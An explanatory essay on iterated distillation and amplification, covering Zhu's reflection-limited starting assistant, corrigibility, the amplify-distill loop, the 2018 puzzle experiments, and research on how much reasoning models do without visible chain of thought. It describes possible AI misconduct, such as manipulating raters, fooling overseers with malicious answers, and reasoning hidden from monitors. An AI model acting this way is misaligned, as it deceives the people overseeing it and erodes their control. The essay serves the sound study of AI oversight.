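# Bootstrapping safer and more capable AI by amplifying a restricted question-answering assistant

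## What is the proposal?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed way to train powerful AI systems that stay helpful and under human control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it from about 2016. One version starts from a question-answering assistant that its developers deliberately keep weak, for example by giving it very little time to think. People train this assistant to be cooperative, combine many copies of it into a stronger system, use that system to train a better assistant, and repeat the process with that one. Christiano did much of this work at OpenAI, where, according to Filan (2021), he eventually ran the language model alignment team.

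### Tasks that people cannot judge

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how good an output was that is used to adjust the model. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can work out who won. For labelling pictures or driving a car well, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour or rate what the model does. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the situation to judge how well a machine is doing them. People could wait to see results, such as economic growth several years after a policy change, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late.

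Developers often fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that roughly tracks what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model trained hard for high satisfaction scores may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Weak judges have little to teach a model, and they can also teach it the wrong thing, because a rater who cannot tell a good answer from a convincing bad one will reward both, and the bad one may be easier to produce.

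The gap widens as a model learns more than its supervisor knows. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives the example of an AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means, so cannot approve or reject the plan. An AI doing serious work would also probably go through billions or trillions of such evaluations, far more than anyone could hire people to make.

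### The passage in Zhu's FAQ

In IDA, the human judge gets help from an earlier, weaker AI that people have already managed to train well. This leaves open where the first trustworthy helper comes from. Alex Zhu addresses that in section 2.1.1 of *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (July 2018). He begins the section with the question of why we should trust an assistant to learn what a person knows and values well enough to be useful, when much of it is implicit.

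Zhu asks the reader to imagine a question-answering system that has learned detailed models of how things work from all of Wikipedia. It can combine what it knows to answer new questions about social interactions or the physical world. Zhu compares it to Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers to factual questions, "but much better", and regards it as an early form of artificial general intelligence. The developers then restrict the system, for example by limiting how long it may reflect when it answers, and train it in this restricted state to be corrigible (roughly, cooperative and open to correction). They trust that it is "too limited to do anything dangerous that the overseer couldn’t recognize as dangerous". The restricted system becomes the starting point for IDA, which is supposed to produce systems of arbitrarily high capability.

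Zhu does not argue in this passage that a short reflection time would make a system harmless to this degree, or say how short it would have to be. Zhu's system needs the restriction because it starts out knowing so much. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model began by answering at random and learned everything during the process, so it had no abilities to contain at the start.

It seems fair to treat the plan as Christiano's, but unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording of one short answer. Zhu wrote the FAQ after many conversations with Christiano, to clear up common confusions, and describes its contents as "my own views of Paul’s views". Zhu did not intend it as an introduction or an airtight defence. Christiano had asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts. According to a note Zhu added later, Christiano had no major disagreements with the FAQ and endorsed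 it as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. Two years on, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) still listed the FAQ among the main resources on IDA.

Zhu refers the reader to *Automated assistants*, a post from *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, for this answer. In the post, Christiano designs an assistant around a predictor, a model that predicts how the user would carry out a command. Users can make prediction easier by spelling out their thinking in small steps. For example, to find out whether 3 × 8 is greater than 5 × 5, the user asks for each product and then compares 24 with 25.

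Christiano considers training the predictor on ratings of its responses. This creates the safety problem, because a strong predictor might find responses that score highly for bad reasons, including malicious responses that fool the rater. To protect against this, he suggests working with predictors "too simple to be ingeniously malicious" and using the assistant's help to avoid being fooled by a carefully crafted answer.

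Christiano's post doesn't discuss reflection time or corrigibility. It supports the general idea that a model's weakness can protect the person rating it, but the weakness he has in mind is simplicity. Zhu's assistant is a knowledgeable model with little time to think, so an argument that a simple model is safe may not apply to it. Christiano also warns that most predictors will be strong in some respects and weak in others, and that people will not understand exactly what a given predictor does or doesn't know. This caution applies to Zhu's assistant as well as to simple models.

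### The main terms

One example can illustrate all the terms. An engineer has a hundred-page design document and wants to know the biggest risks of building what it describes.

The *assistant* is the AI model that answers questions, and the developers train a new one in each round. Its *reflection time* is how much time or computation it may use before answering. With a tight limit, it might be able to answer only a narrow question, such as whether the pump on page 40 has a backup. The *overseer* judges the assistant's answers and trains it. In the first round, the overseer is the engineer alone, who can check page 40. In later rounds, it is the engineer with a team of assistants.

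*Amplification* turns an existing assistant into a stronger but slower system by letting a person work with many copies of it, or with one copy for longer. The engineer might ask a separate copy about each part of the document, then combine the replies into a view of the whole design. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for such a system, where H is the human and X is the assistant. H picks a series of useful subquestions, X answers each one, and H decides on the final answer after seeing the replies.

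*Distillation* trains a new, faster assistant to do what the amplified system does or approves of. After distillation, the engineer could ask a single model for the main risks and immediately get an answer close to the one the whole team had to piece together. IDA is named for the repeated alternation of amplification and distillation.

*Corrigible* needs more care, because people use the word in several ways. It often refers to something narrow, such as an AI that respects its off switch. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses it "in the broadest possible sense". He wants AI systems that help him to:

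- find out whether he built the right AI, and correct any mistakes
- stay informed about the AI's behaviour and avoid unpleasant surprises
- make better decisions and clarify his own preferences
- acquire resources and remain in effective control of them
- make sure that his AI systems go on doing all of this

For a corrigible agent of the kind Christiano describes, turning off when the overseer presses the button is a special case of doing what the overseer prefers, so its designers don't need to balance its incentives delicately. In the engineer's case, a corrigible assistant would point out the mistake if it noticed the engineer misreading its answer about the pump. It would ask whether "risks" included cost overruns if it could not tell and the difference mattered.

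Zhu describes training the assistant to take actions that the overseer would rate highly, say on a scale from 1 to 5, if they saw them. The assistant doesn't have to learn human values in detail, because even a crude understanding of people is enough to predict that they would object to attempts to kill or manipulate them. The overseer also questions the assistant about why it acted as it did, in as much depth as necessary, and penalises explanations that don't hold up. Zhu concedes that nothing guarantees these explanations match the assistant's actual reasoning. Getting intelligible accounts of a model's reasoning was the part of the agenda that Christiano was working on most in 2018.

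### What the approach promises

Zhu's stated aim is to let people build arbitrarily powerful assistants that can compete with unsafe alternatives and that only try to help their operators, never to kill or manipulate them. Zhu imagines two countries in an AI arms race, both aware of the danger and neither willing to limit the power of its systems. If both build their AIs this way, the AIs stay under their operators' control and may help to broker a treaty. Alternatively, the countries go to war and the winner sets up a world government, which Zhu still considers better than extinction. Christiano makes the same demand in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, where he looks for methods that are "secure, competitive, and scalable". The weak assistant can therefore only be a starting point, because a developer who stopped there might have something safe but would soon lose ground to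 rivals who had accepted no such limit.

The promise is about what the assistant *tries* to do. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned assistant may also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect because it doesn't know enough about the world, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Zhu responds similarly to the worry that many subtle mistakes could add up to a catastrophe, arguing that people working without AI could also make subtle mistakes.

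Zhu also says that the approach does not aim to prevent nuclear war or dictatorship, make centuries' worth of philosophical progress, or solve the problem of specifying human values. The assistants will not do these things by themselves, but they would help as a large, competent staff would. A thousand capable people working together for ten years could make real headway on preventing nuclear war, and an assistant might deliver similar benefits sooner and at much lower cost.

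Zhu considers an AI that accidentally leads its user to a terrible conclusion through reasoning the user approves of at every step. Zhu calls this "a potentially severe problem", but Christiano does not aim to prevent it, since a very clever human helper could do the same. The passage on the restricted assistant sets a higher bar, requiring an assistant that cannot do *anything* dangerous that the overseer would fail to recognise. Read literally, this covers accidents as well as deliberate plots.

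### Four premises

Short as the passage is, the plan needs four separate claims to be true.

1. The limit really reduces what the assistant can do.
2. An assistant so limited cannot do harm that its overseer would miss.
3. Good behaviour learned under the limit lasts once capability grows.
4. The amplified overseer stays ahead of each new assistant.

Zhu takes the effect of the limit for granted, but it is not obvious. A system that has absorbed all of Wikipedia may be able to do a lot with very little thought.

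Zhu gives no support in the passage for the claim about unnoticed harm, though the proposal depends on it more than it may seem to. In later rounds, Zhu expects assistants that have already proved trustworthy to do most of the inspecting. The first round has no such assistants, so the limit alone has to ensure that an unaided person can judge the assistant.

Zhu's case that good behaviour will last relies on Christiano's intuition that corrigibility is simple enough to learn and tends to reinforce itself. Christiano grants that this could be wrong and, according to Zhu, would then be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

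To keep the overseer more capable than the assistant it oversees, Zhu proposes that each distilled assistant be stronger than the one before it but much weaker than the amplified version of that earlier assistant. The amplified system could then see through any subversive plan the new assistant came up with.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. If a short reflection time restricted very little, the first assistant might still be harmless for another reason, such as the simplicity that Christiano relied on in *Automated assistants*. But a mistake about the first assistant would be hard to correct later, because copies of it would help check its successors. The claims about lasting good behaviour and the overseer's lead have to hold in every round, so early success would not show that they are true.

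In 2018 Zhu judged the agenda "not very close" to complete and stressed that Christiano was optimistic about it but did not believe he had a solution. Christiano listed four open problems as the most important: guarantees about worst-case behaviour, ways of extracting useful information from a model's internal workings, a formal account of corrigibility, and a way to amplify an assistant without introducing new misbehaviour. He did not list the question of whether a limit on reflection restricts an assistant enough. One critique, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, holds that IDA is a dead end because AIs built this way would never become powerful enough to matter much, but that the idea of an AI guided by its supervisor's approval may still be worth saving.

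## How does a weak assistant become a stronger one?

Developers who want something more useful than Zhu's restricted assistant have to train a stronger one and still be able to tell whether it is behaving well. Christiano's method relies largely on giving the person who checks an answer more time than was spent producing it. With a week and some help, a person can often judge an answer that someone a little cleverer produced in a minute.

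### Judging by thinking longer

Christiano described the basic mechanism, which he called bootstrapping, in December 2014. He was working on approval-directed agents, AI systems that choose whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. Such agents work best with a very smart overseer, and it was unclear where to find one, so Christiano suggested building one up in stages. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then think for a long time and oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on until the limit is the available technology rather than the overseer's ability.

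In his illustration, an AI called Arthur proposes actions and a person called Hugh rates them. Hugh may ask Arthur for advice before he gives a rating. Hugh could also rate that advice, again with Arthur's help, and so on without end. Nobody has to carry out the whole regress, because the developers ask Hugh about a random sample of Arthur's proposals and train a model to predict his ratings of the rest. At first Arthur knows too little to help Hugh. As Arthur improves, the two of them together judge proposals better, which in turn improves Arthur's training.

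Christiano's 2016 proposal, ALBA, applied this to reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) describes the process in a few steps. An expert trains a weak agent. The two then work together and think for longer, to find better decisions than either would reach quickly. Then the process repeats. The slides outline a program whose main function is named "hopefully_aligned_agent".

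Christiano also listed what was missing: a reliable way for the expert to train the weaker agent, and a way for the human, the agent and the extra time together to outperform the agent alone "while remaining aligned". Jessica Taylor, in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, objected that ALBA covered only systems that work by learning, not those that rely on search or logic. She also thought that it rested on plausibility arguments, which are hard to turn into proofs or research. Christiano replied that learning was already the dominant part of powerful AI and posed the harder safety problem. He did not expect a formal argument for the amplification step, but hoped for plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence.

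IDA keeps ALBA's alternation. Christiano's series of posts *Iterated Amplification* presents IDA as a general outline in which developers can use different methods for rewarding the assistant, amplifying it and making it robust.

### The loop

The most exact version comes from Christiano and colleagues. With Amplify^H(X) again standing for the human H working with copies of the current assistant X, one round goes like this:

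1. Take a question Q from a broad collection of questions.
2. H chooses a subquestion Q₁ that would help to answer Q. A copy of X answers it, giving A₁ = X(Q₁).
3. H reads A₁ and chooses the next subquestion. This continues for a fixed number of steps, k.
4. H reads all the subanswers and decides on a final answer, A. This is the answer of Amplify^H(X) to Q.
5. After many such questions, train a new assistant on the pairs (Q, A), so that it gives A directly when it receives Q.
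6. Put the new assistant in the place of X and start again.

X_new = Distill(Amplify^H(X)). The collection of questions has to include both the questions people care about and the kinds of subquestions H will ask. Otherwise X would not be trained to answer H's subquestions.

The method requires that a person can coordinate several copies well enough to beat one copy working alone. The copies can run one after another, and they don't have to collaborate efficiently. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next assistant still has something to learn. Christiano and colleagues think coordinating ten copies is easier than organising ten people, because nobody has to manage the copies' incentives or office politics.

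In practice, the loop differs from the list in two ways. Training runs continuously rather than in separate rounds, so X's training targets change as X improves. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ generates most of the training data, so X learns about H's judgement mostly through H′.

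### One question over two rounds

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Imagine that H is a transport planner, and that X has already learned to answer narrow factual questions by copying the planner's own answers. (The figures here are made up.)

In the first round, the question is which design is better for commuters from the eastern suburbs. The planner asks four copies of X one question each, covering the average journey time and the frequency of delays under each design. The copies look up the relevant pages, and the planner sees only their four short replies: design A takes 31 minutes but runs late one day in five, while design B takes 36 minutes and runs late one day in thirty. None of the copies has to decide which design is better. The planner decides that commuters care more about arriving on time than about a shorter journey,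 and answers "B". Training on this answer and thousands like it produces X₁, which can answer a question of this size without splitting it up.

In the second round, the planner is asked which design the city should build. The planner asks copies of X₁ which design is more useful to passengers, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. One copy replies that B is more useful. The planner doesn't see the journey times this time, but the earlier decision about punctuality shaped the reply, because X₁ learned from it. The planner then decides whether B's advantage justifies its higher cost, and the result becomes training material for X₂.

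The human's judgement enters when the planner chooses what to ask and weighs the replies. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will pick up these value judgements as it learns to make sophisticated decisions. But the planner sees less of the detail as the questions get bigger. If X₁ had learned to care far too much about punctuality, the planner would see only a confident verdict in favour of B, and would have to become suspicious and ask more questions to find the mistake.

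The new assistant doesn't have to reason in the planner's steps. It learns from questions and final answers, and may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be very inefficient. It seems less welcome for the overseer, who could approve every step in Amplify^H(X) without knowing how X_new reaches the same answer.

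### Training by imitation or by reward

The planner's assistants learned by imitation, with each new assistant trained to predict the answers the amplified system wrote. The overseer never has to evaluate a strange proposal, because the new assistant trains only on answers the overseer produced. If the copying goes well, the new assistant will give the answers the overseer would have given, only faster, but small copying errors may build up over many rounds.

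Alternatively, the new assistant can propose answers for the amplified system to score. People can often recognise a good answer they would not have thought of. An assistant trained this way might suggest a third transit design, and the planner's team could check its cost and likely use before rating it. Rewarding or penalising the assistant's reasons also gives the overseer some influence over how it thinks. However, the assistant could learn to exploit the score, the danger Christiano raised in *Automated assistants*.

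*Paul's research agenda FAQ* combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Zhu uses imitation mainly for "getting this new agent off the ground". Most of the assurance that the assistant will behave well comes from reinforcement learning. The amplified system helps set the reward, and the assistant has to answer questions about its own thinking. Zhu calls it a common misconception that Christiano's plan consists only of copying an assistant, running the copy for longer and copying again.

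Christiano similarly says in his comments on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that his favoured way to distil is to maximise the overseer's approval. Relying on approval would severely limit an assistant meant to surpass its overseer. He argues that this limit matters little when the goal is only an assistant weaker than the overseer, because the assistant can defer to the overseer's view of what will work out in the long run.

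### Two steps forward, one step back

Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale, and the current assistant is at 10. A person working with many copies of it reaches 12. The developers then distil this system into a new assistant that reaches 11, which is better than the old assistant but weaker than the system that trained and judged it. In the next round, amplification raises ability from 11 to 13 and distillation lowers it to 12, a pattern Zhu describes as repeatedly taking two steps forward and one step back.

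If amplification adds *a* and distillation loses *d*, an assistant at level *s* produces an overseer at *s + a* and a new assistant at *s + a − d*. The assistant improves only if *a* is larger than *d*. The overseer is ahead of the new assistant by *d*, so *d* must also be larger than zero. Developers would normally want distillation to lose as little as possible, but this loss is what keeps the overseer ahead.

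Some loss is likely because the new assistant has to answer quickly what the amplified system worked out over many calls to X, and it learns by imperfect copying or from the amplified system's scores. The amplified system can also examine a suspicious plan in far more depth than the assistant could when it made the plan. These examinations take a lot of resources, so Zhu proposes making them rarely and at random. *My Understanding* suggests that the small step from one assistant to the next might also let developers use less powerful but safer learning techniques, since distillation never has to turn a model with no abilities into a very strong one.

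The trained model is expected to be weaker than the amplified system, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examines a version that uses only imitation, in which the amplified system inspects the model every time the training target changes. The amplified system is then at least as strong as any target the model has learned to imitate. But the model could become stronger than its targets if it found a much more compact way to do what they do. Hubinger adds that the method needs this kind of compression for training to be competitive with other ways of building AI. When training uses reward, there is even less reason to expect the amplified system's answers to limit how capable the model becomes.

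The single scale also hides differences between skills. An assistant at 11 could be worse than its overseer at nearly everything but better at persuasion, in which case the overseer's average lead would be little reassurance.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had already shown that alternating slow search with fast learning can greatly improve a system. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described it as part of a long-standing ambition to build algorithms that reach superhuman performance with no human input. The next day, Christiano published a comparison with his own plan in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017).

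The program learns to predict, from the board position, which move it will eventually choose (*p*) and which player will win (*v*). To pick a move, it runs 1,600 steps of a tree search, which explores possible moves and replies, using *p* and *v* to decide where to look. The search is slow, but it finds better moves than *p* does alone. The program then trains *p* to predict the move the search chose. The improved *p* makes later searches better, which gives *p* better moves to learn from. In IDA's terms, the search is amplification and training *p* is distillation.

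The big difference from iterated amplification is that the rules of Go determine who has won. When Christiano reposted the piece in 2019, Charlie Steiner commented that somebody wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, so the program always gets some correction from outside. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

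IDA has no final score like the win or loss that lets AlphaGo Zero train without people. A good answer is whatever H arrives at by asking sensible subquestions and weighing the replies, so Christiano's method needs a human, whose choices are the only definition of the goal. H can answer the easiest questions alone, which gives the loop some grounding in reality. On harder questions, if X's answers and H's view of them went wrong together, there would be no outcome like a lost game to reveal the error.

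The comparison with Go also makes it easy to overlook the difference between being able to help and trying to help. Alex Mennen (2018) noted in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people tend to measure a Go program's success on a single axis. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that alternating amplification and distillation can raise ability, but little evidence that an assistant would keep its good intentions in the process. Christiano didn't think every kind of amplification would preserve them. He wrote that using AlphaGo Zero's search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, but that letting the system "think longer" might, if it was close enough to aligned at the start.

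### The 2018 experiment

Without an outside score, it was unclear whether X would learn anything from the loop or whether X and its moving target would drift off course together. Christiano gave this as part of the reason for the experiments that he, Shlegeris and Amodei published in October 2018.

Christiano later recalled, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. He and his colleagues could not yet implement anything more elaborate than reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs directly. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained that tasks beyond human ability were too hard for a prototype, and that using a real person would add complications. The team instead wrote a short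 program to stand in for the human, H, and chose five puzzles that a computer could mark.

In each puzzle, the model received a set of facts and had to answer questions about them. In one, the facts described a way of shuffling 64 items, and the model had to work out where an item would end up after repeating the shuffle up to 63 times. The scripted H left the computation to X. For 20 repeats, it asked X where the item would be after 10, then where an item starting from there would be after another 10. The other puzzles worked in a similar way.

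| Task | Question | How the script splits it | Calls to the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after many repeats of one shuffle? | Ask about half the repeats, then ask again from the new place | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
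| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Ask for the first stop, then for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

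The models started on small puzzles and moved on to larger ones when their accuracy reached 85%. Christiano and colleagues compared them with models trained in the ordinary way, on correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown", although it took about twice as much computation per question. The researchers wanted it to come close to ordinary training without ever showing the model a correct answer to the full questions, and had not expected it to be faster.

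The saving in expert effort was much larger. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the script. Splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it, and H′ could take over the splitting once it had been trained on enough examples. Christiano and colleagues expected this advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, but warned that the numbers would be much bigger, since imitating H might require a high-quality language model.

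On the shuffling task, X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from, which fits the "two steps forward, one step back" pattern. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level easier, because it needed several correct replies at once. If X were right 95% of the time and H needed two independent replies, both replies would be right only about 90% of the time. Despite these errors, X kept improving, and the amplified system improved with it.

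This is encouraging evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside score, at least for puzzles with clean rules. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment could not show whether people can split up messy real questions. It also left out most of what makes the process dangerous. A script cannot be flattered or misled in the way a tired planner can, and a model that answers in a few symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30 has little means of misleading anyone. When the script needed a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, it received the correct answer automatically rather than from X.

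Every question also had one right answer, so the experiment could not measure good behavior separately from capability. X learned only by imitation, whereas Zhu's case for safety depends mostly on rewards and on questioning the assistant about its reasoning. The experiment included neither, and it had no limit on reflection time for the script to exploit.

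## What does a limit on thinking time restrict?

Zhu's plan begins with an assistant that knows a great deal but has very little time to use that knowledge. How much the time limit weakens the assistant depends on how much of its ability comes from thinking while it answers rather than from training.

### Knowledge and reasoning steps

An assistant that has learned from Wikipedia may know that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. To answer the question "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?", it has to use the first fact to find the second. A time limit can stop it from making that connection, but both facts stay in the model.

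A time limit also leaves habits and intuitions intact. A chess grandmaster with a few seconds per move still beats most amateurs, because years of practice have turned long calculations into quick recognition. Training does the same for AlphaGo Zero's move predictor, and distillation is supposed to do it for the assistant. If distillation works, the same time limit will restrict a later assistant less than an earlier one.

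A model that knows two facts may not be able to combine them quickly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts so that the models could not have memorised the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, although they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. How a model learned a fact seems to affect what it can quickly do with it.

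A time limit is also separate from limits on how much of a question each assistant sees and how far ahead training rewards it for planning.

### Reflection time in current models

Zhu wrote in 2018, before large language models became the usual kind of assistant. Most of these models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, in which the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. The model can think for longer by writing a chain of thought before its final answer, because every token it writes becomes input to the next pass.

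"Reflection time" could refer to several things. Developers can cap the chain of thought at, for example, 1,000 tokens, or make the model answer immediately with no written reasoning. Even then, the model can do any computation that fits into a forward pass. How much fits depends on the number of layers, which developers choose when they design the model.

A cap on length may only loosely restrict how much a model thinks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set reasoning budgets by giving models a maximum number of tokens and instructions such as "think harder". Models wrote more when the budget was larger, but the correlation was only modest, so a budget of this kind guides length without strictly limiting it.

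Developers can instead cut the reasoning off and force an answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The model got 13% of the problems right with the first quarter of its reasoning, 33% with half, and 60% with three quarters. These scores closely followed how often the retained part already contained the answer (16%, 38% and 68%). On these problems, a model that was cut off could add little to what it had already written.

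The limit also has to cover every place the assistant can write. A model with its reasoning switched off could still think in code comments if it had access to a programming tool.

### What the mathematics says

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve depending on how fast *t(n)*, the number of intermediate tokens it writes, grows with the input length *n*.

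| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle | Cannot always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About log *n* | At most the problems in L, which need very little working memory | Still cannot always tell whether a route exists |
| About *n* | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve | Can follow such a machine through a long series of inputs |
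| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² | With any polynomial allowed, exactly P, the problems an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Can tell whether a route exists |

Their main result, slightly simplified, is:

TIME(*t(n)*) ⊆ CoT(*t(n)*) ⊆ SPACE(*t(n)* + log *n*)

CoT(*t(n)*) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with *t(n)* intermediate tokens. A transformer can use these tokens to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at about one token per step. It cannot solve problems that need much more memory than *t(n)* + log *n*.

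The results about what transformers *cannot* do assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. They also assume that certain classes of problems are different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody had proved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. The results about what transformers *can* do require small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. They show that suitable settings for the model exist, but not that training would find them.

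According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

This supports Zhu's first premise, because an assistant that cannot write intermediate steps must fail at some kinds of long problem, however much it knows. But the theorem applies as inputs grow without end while the model stays the same size. It doesn't establish how long a question has to be before the limit matters, so a developer can't use it to conclude that a particular assistant is weak enough.

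He and his colleagues looked for that point with a puzzle about an object that has 60 possible orientations. The model gets a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation. A random guess is right about 1.7% of the time. According to earlier theoretical work, no circuit of fixed depth can do noticeably better than guessing once the list is long enough.

Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When the researchers replaced these notes with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained to work without notes could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A model can evidently perform many steps in a single pass if it was trained for exactly that task.

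The researchers also described the puzzle in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, the largest model solved 62% of puzzles with four rotations, but allowing it fewer than 512 tokens of reasoning did not help. With no reasoning, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3% at any length. He and colleagues present this as agreeing with their theory, but the theory doesn't imply failure on four rotations, since a tiny two-layer model could follow more than that. Qwen3 had probably not learned to do this puzzle in one pass. A time limit can therefore restrict a model much more than is mathematically necessary, but further training could remove the extra restriction.

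### What models can do without writing

Current models lose most, but not all, of their ability to solve ordinary mathematics problems when they have to answer immediately. He and colleagues tested four open models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered their scores by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model kept the most accuracy. On the harder AIME problems from 2024, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from remembering published answers, which a time limit would not prevent.

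Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, measured how many facts a model can chain together before it writes anything. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes questions like the one about Tesla, built from facts that models already know. A two-hop question requires using one fact to find another, and a three-hop question adds a third fact. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question as filler.

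| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google offers no way to turn off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt had to start its answer for it and count any visible reasoning as a failure, and he thinks there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

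These results suggest that a model answering immediately can make two or three connections between facts it learned from ordinary text, and that this number is growing. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling with this. One of Gao's test questions was which element has an atomic number equal to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler. Greenblatt tested models from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

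Counting to 300 helps because, according to He and colleagues, filler gives a model *width* rather than *depth*. Each extra position in the text lets the model do more work in parallel, such as looking up several facts at once, but it doesn't lengthen the sequence of steps in which one result depends on another. Greenblatt's results fit this explanation to some extent, since models were better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain of the same length.

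Recalling the facts is also part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three links perfectly, and chains of four more than 75% of the time. An overseer who gives a restricted assistant a longer or more helpful prompt also makes it more capable, even if it isn't allowed to write any extra words.

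### How much can happen between readable words

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure how much thinking a model can do without showing it in a readable form. The paper treats a model as a circuit of simple operations, each combining at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through something a person can read, such as a word in the chain of thought.

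For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth. These figures count arithmetic operations, not steps in an argument, so a depth of 11,662 doesn't mean a model can make thousands of deductions in one pass. The measure is more useful for comparing designs.

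Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of each layer and *S* is the length of the text. With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 to the depth. Doubling the width adds only 4 per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total depth. Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models more capable in ways other than adding layers, including longer chains of thought. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model of the usual reasoning type with a depth above 17,000.

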